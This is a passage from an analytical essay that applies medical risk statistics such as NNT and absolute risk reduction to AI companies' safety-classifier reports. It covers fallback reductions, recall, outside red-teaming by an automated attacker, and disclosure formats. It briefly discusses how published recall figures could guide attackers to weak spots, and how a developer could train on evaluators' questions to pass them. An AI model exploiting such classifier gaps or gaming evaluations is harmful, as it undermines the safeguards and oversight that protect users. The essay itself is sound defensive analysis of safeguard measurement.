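People who set budgets respond the same way. For *Evidence based purchasing* (1995), Fahey, Griffiths and Peters sent members of English health authorities the results of research on breast screening and on rehabilitation for heart patients, each summarised in four ways. The 140 who replied were most willing to pay for a programme when its benefit was given as a relative risk reduction. The effect was larger for breast screening, where the outcome is rarer. Only three people noticed that all four summaries described the same results. These studies asked about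 hypothetical decisions, so the effect on real ones may be smaller.

Many medical journals ask researchers to follow the CONSORT checklist when they report a trial. Since 2010, it has recommended giving both absolute and relative effects for any outcome that either happens or doesn't. Doctors need the relative effect as well as the absolute one because their patients' baseline risks may differ from those in the trial. AI companies have the same reason to publish both, since their safeguards cover groups of users with very different baseline risks.

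### Converting the 85% fall in biology fallbacks

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. To calculate the absolute reduction, we need to know what share of sessions had a fallback before the update and what share of those fallbacks concerned biology. The best available figure for the share of sessions with a fallback is the rate at launch, which was less than 5%. The next table uses 5% and tries several values for the biology share.

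| Biology's share of all fallbacks | Fall in all fallbacks | Sessions spared a fallback, per 100 | One session spared in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 4.25 | 24 |
| 80% | 68% | 3.4 | 29 |
| 50% | 43% | 2.1 | 47 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.4 | 235 |

The last row might resemble a programming tool, where most flagged requests probably concern cybersecurity. The update's benefit could therefore differ tenfold between two of Anthropic's products, even if it reduced biology fallbacks by the same proportion in both.

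The table assumes that the launch rate still applied in August, that Anthropic's tests resembled real traffic, and that each affected session had only one fallback. The third assumption matters for people who ask many questions. If a student asked ten biology questions in one session that would have been blocked before the update, and each now had an independent 85% chance of getting through, the student would have about a 20% chance of seeing no fallback.

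Anthropic has also described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it said the drop was in biology fallbacks in general. In September, it said the safeguards fired 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests made up 70% of biology fallbacks and nothing else changed, total biology fallbacks would have fallen by about 60%, not 85%. A virologist might have seen no improvement under either description, because Fable still diverted virology requests.

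Details like these easily get lost when people repeat a figure. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported 85% fewer interventions for "medical or biology questions" but did not mention how common the interventions had been.

The most important missing figure is the change in harmful requests missed, because even a very small loss of protection could outweigh the benefit to users. The earlier example about Fable's launch used 100 million sessions. If the update prevents a fallback in 4.25% of that many sessions, and each fallback costs the user $1, the benefit is $4.25 million. If a biological catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, raising the chance of one by more than 1 in 2.4 million would outweigh that benefit.

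Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone makes a serious attempt during those sessions, and that the attempt succeeds if the classifier misses it. The update's expected harm would then equal its benefit if it made the classifier about 0.4 percentage points more likely to miss the attempt, so a fall in recall from 99% to 98.5% would be enough to cancel the benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small, Anthropic would have to test each version on about 7,700 harmful prompts, or somewhat fewer if it used the same prompts for both.

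The update may have been a clear improvement, since a retrained classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. But readers can't tell from the 85% figure whether recall rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Converting the 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions

The September announcement of Fable 5.1 included a similar figure for cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, and also that Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. If 5% of Claude Code sessions previously had one cybersecurity intervention each, and the rest had none, the change would prevent an intervention in one session in 33. If 1% had one, it would prevent an intervention in one session in 167. The share of Claude Code sessions with an intervention could have been higher than the launch rate of under 5%, because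 that rate was an average over all users, and programmers may trigger the cybersecurity safeguards more often than most.

The number of false positives is also different from the number of interventions. Part of the fall came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. The following numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 sessions | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
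|---|---|---|
| Blocked searches for flaws in source code | 20 | 0 |
| Other harmless requests blocked | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 10 | 10 |
| All interventions | 50 | 20 |

Interventions fall by 60%. Under the old rules, blocking a search for flaws counts as correct, so false positives fall from 20 to 10, or by 50%. Under the new rules, those blocks count as mistakes, so false positives fall from 40 to 10, or by 75%. The change in the rules may well be right, but a company should report separately how much of an improvement comes from looser rules and how much from fewer mistakes.

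The size of a reported improvement also depends on the date of the baseline. Anthropic compared the new safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". In July, as a condition of Fable's return, it had added a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. If interventions had risen that month from, for example, 2 to 4 per 100 sessions, a 60% cut would bring them to 1.6, only 20% below the level at launch. Anthropic expects significantly fewer false positives than at launch, so some of the improvement probably remains when measured from launch.

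For cybersecurity, but not for biology, Anthropic published some evidence about recall alongside the improvement. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example in Anthropic's own coverage test, according to the model's system card. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, also ran an automated attacker that tried to get useful information on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve either attack or defence. It succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, no successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, and the next attacker may use better methods. Even so, these results give some reason to believe that the burden fell without much loss of protection.

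### What current safety documents disclose

Companies publish most of their safety results in the system cards or model cards that accompany new models. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that a card should let readers trace the steps from measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Calculating an ARR requires much the same steps, with a number at each one.

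Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives enough detail to calculate an NNT for one safeguard, the app's standing instructions. They prevent about 4.9 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests, so the NNT is about 21 harmful requests, with a range of 18 to 24 if the published margins are 95% intervals.

That is an unusually precise estimate, but it counts answers graded as harmful, many of which would hurt nobody. Anthropic grades this test harshly on purpose. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Many such answers discouraged drug use but still counted as failures because they included practical detail. The NNT also covers only harmful requests. If one in 1,000 sensitive requests were harmful, the NNT across all sensitive requests would be about 21,000.

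OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety reports that the model gave safer responses to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI drew the requests from real use and from testers who were trying to break the model, which makes them a harder test than ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that finding no failures in tests of the model's own conduct does not establish that it is reliable in every setting.

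In a safety report on its earlier model Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind considers how a model might help someone cause severe harm with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It uses literature, case studies and expert judgement to estimate the expected harm. It calls these estimates highly uncertain but useful for deciding which dangers to work on first.

| Document | What the company describes | What an ARR in real use requires as well |
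|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 | Rates of harmful answers and wrongful refusals, with margins of error, measured without the production classifiers | The same rates with the classifiers on, how common such requests are, and how often a harmful answer leads to harm |
| OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra | Safer answers and fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests | Both models' rates, how common such requests are, and how often a harmful answer leads to harm |
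| Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro | How it estimates expected harm, and how uncertain the estimates are | Estimates of that harm with and without each safeguard |

Each company describes a different part of the calculation, which makes it hard to compare their safeguards. A shared set of test requests, weighted by how common they are in real use, would make comparison easier. Companies can produce rates for real traffic. Anthropic estimated that Fable's hidden limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, and OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis.

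### A one-page format

In medicine, Siwek and Newman introduced a series of short summaries that put a treatment's NNT and NNH in one box, followed by the evidence. A company could publish a similar page for each major safeguard and each important change to one. The format below is a proposal, and no company appears to use it. The last column contains the entries for the August biology update.

| Item | What to report | August 2026 biology update |
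|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The old and new safeguards, and what else was running | Fable 5's launch classifier and the retrained one, both with fallback to a weaker model |
| Unit and period | Sessions, requests or users, and the dates | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests; dates unknown |
| Baseline risk | Expected harm without the safeguard, with a range | Unknown for this classifier; Anthropic's range for all new biological weapons is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade |
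| ARR and NNT | The harm prevented before and after the change, including any change in recall | Unknown |
| False positives per harm prevented | A range based on the range for baseline risk | Unknown |
| Burden by user group | Rates before and after, for each kind of work | Far fewer fallbacks for everyday health questions; virology, toxicology and molecular design still diverted; rates unknown |
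| Cut-off and reason | How wide the safety margin is, and why | Narrower than at launch, because the classifier better separates harmless from dual-use requests; exact cut-off unknown |
| Review date | When the company will reconsider the cut-off | Unknown |

Anthropic could fill in several of the unknown cells from its own logs and tests, including the dates, the change in recall on a test set and the burden on each group. The baseline risk is the only input that nobody can measure directly, but a company can publish a range for it and use that range in the rest of the page's calculations. A reader who thinks the low baseline is more realistic can then see what it implies, as in the earlier ransomware example.

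A company can report the burden by group without knowing anyone's profession if it sorts sessions by subject and by product. It can also report the fallback rate among the 1% of users the safeguard interrupts most. If that rate were 90% while the average was 1%, readers would know that the safeguard made the model nearly useless for some people.

The summaries that Siwek and Newman introduced also have a colour: green if the benefits outweigh the harms, yellow if the benefits are unclear, red if there are neither benefits nor significant harms, and black if the harms outweigh the benefits. On the published evidence, the August update would probably be yellow. A company shouldn't choose its own colour, because the choice depends on how many blocked requests a prevented harm is worth, and readers may judge that differently.

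A page can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards in July, August and September, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another version of the model in November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) allows for updates from time to time. A safer rule is to update the page whenever the model, the classifier or the cut-off changes, and on the review date if nothing has changed.

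### Problems with the NNT

Some statisticians dislike the NNT, partly because its confidence interval is hard to interpret, and their objections apply to AI as well. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and Fable 5 did so 58% of the time, each with a margin of 14 points. The 2-point improvement gives an NNT of 50 conversations. But if the margins are independent 95% intervals, the true difference could be anything from 18 points worse to 22 points better. Expressed as an NNT, that interval runs from about 5 up to infinity, where the models are equally good, and then back down to an NNH of about 6. The statistician Douglas Altman suggested in 1998 that researchers write such intervals this way, but few readers would find the result easy to follow. The interval for the ARR, from −18 to +22 points, contains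 the same information and is much clearer.

NNTs also can't be averaged. If a safeguard has an NNT of 100 sessions in one product and 10,000 in another of the same size, averaging the two gives 5,050, but the correct combined NNT is 198, which comes from averaging the ARRs.

The period can change the answer completely when a safeguard only delays harm. Suppose 10 of a service's 10 million users would each carry out an attack within a month, and a safeguard delays each attack by six months. Measured after three months, the NNT is 1 million users. After a year, all 10 attacks have happened, so the safeguard has prevented none and has no NNT. The delay may still have been valuable if the victims used it to repair their systems, which is a reason to report results at several dates.

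Finally, people may not respond to an NNT as its supporters hope. In *Number needed to treat*, Kristiansen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2002) offered 675 Danes a hypothetical drug against heart attacks and varied the NNT between 10 and 400. About 80% said they would take the drug, regardless of the NNT. Siwek and Newman note that some experts advise doctors to use visual aids instead of NNTs with patients.

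These are good reasons to report the ARR and its interval first and to present the NNT as another way of expressing the ARR. For general readers, a company could show a grid of 100 sessions before and after a change, with the sessions that had a fallback coloured in. The NNT is still useful for comparing a safeguard's benefits with its burdens, as long as both use the same unit.

### Very small numbers

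Absolute figures can also make catastrophes look trivial. In the earlier example of a safeguard that halved the risk from new biological weapons, the NNT was at least 10 trillion sessions. Siwek and Newman report that doctors generally consider a treatment effective if its NNT is in the single or low double digits, or in the low hundreds if it prevents deaths. By that standard, almost every AI safeguard would look ineffective.

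The comparison is misleading because a session is a much smaller unit than a patient. A patient may take a heart drug every day for five years, with all its side effects, whereas a user usually doesn't notice a safeguard during a session. The safeguard's benefit also looks much larger over a longer period. At the top of Anthropic's range, it lowers the risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% per decade, which saves an expected 1 million lives if the catastrophe would kill 100 million people.

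A company should therefore report the gravest risks per year or per decade for its whole service, and state how bad the harm would be. It should also give both ends of its range, because either end alone could mislead. In Anthropic's range, halving the risk would save an expected 2,500 lives per decade at the bottom and 1 million at the top. A company that published only the higher figure could justify almost any restriction, but many restrictions would look excessive if it published only the lower one.

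### What attackers could learn

Publishing these figures could help attackers, but some cells reveal much more than others. The overall burden on users reveals little, because anyone can already estimate how often a classifier blocks ordinary biology by sending it exam questions, as in the small test with 120 questions. The ARR for a whole service also doesn't show how to get past a safeguard.

Recall is more sensitive information. An attacker who learned that a company's recall was only 95% for a particular kind of weapon would know where to concentrate their efforts. A table of recall by topic, or the exact cut-off, would help them even more.

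A company could publish part of this information by giving a broad range for recall, or by reporting only whether recall rose or fell after a change. It could also publish exact figures for classifiers it no longer uses, such as the one Fable 5 launched with, provided the replacement doesn't share its weaknesses. Publishing strong results might deter attackers. But if only companies with strong results published them, attackers could guess that the others had weak safeguards, so it would be better for all companies to follow the same rule.

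Companies could give the most sensitive figures to outside evaluators in confidence. Many large clinical trials have a similar arrangement, in which a committee of outside experts sees results that the researchers can't see yet and can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is clearly helping or hurting patients. The AI evaluators would be keeping figures from the public instead of from the researchers, but in both cases people who don't run the project examine the evidence.

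An evaluator could receive the complete page, check it against the company's logs and tests, and publish a short statement on whether the public ranges are correct. Anthropic already pays outside companies to attack its safeguards, and considers outside testing when deciding whether to launch a model. That work mainly shows how hard the safeguards are to break. To check a number needed to treat, evaluators would also need data on false positives and repeated attempts, as well as the reasoning behind the baseline.

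Developers and outside evaluators must each keep the other's information confidential. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside testers withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days. A developer that could read the questions could train a model to pass them. Anthropic has since let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data stored until a system that keeps the data in their own cloud accounts is ready. Evaluators would need similar protection for their questions.

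A serious weakness of confidential reports is that the public has to trust the evaluator. A company that pays its evaluators and can replace them may get gentler reviews. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators, or by requiring the company to commit to one before anyone sees the results.
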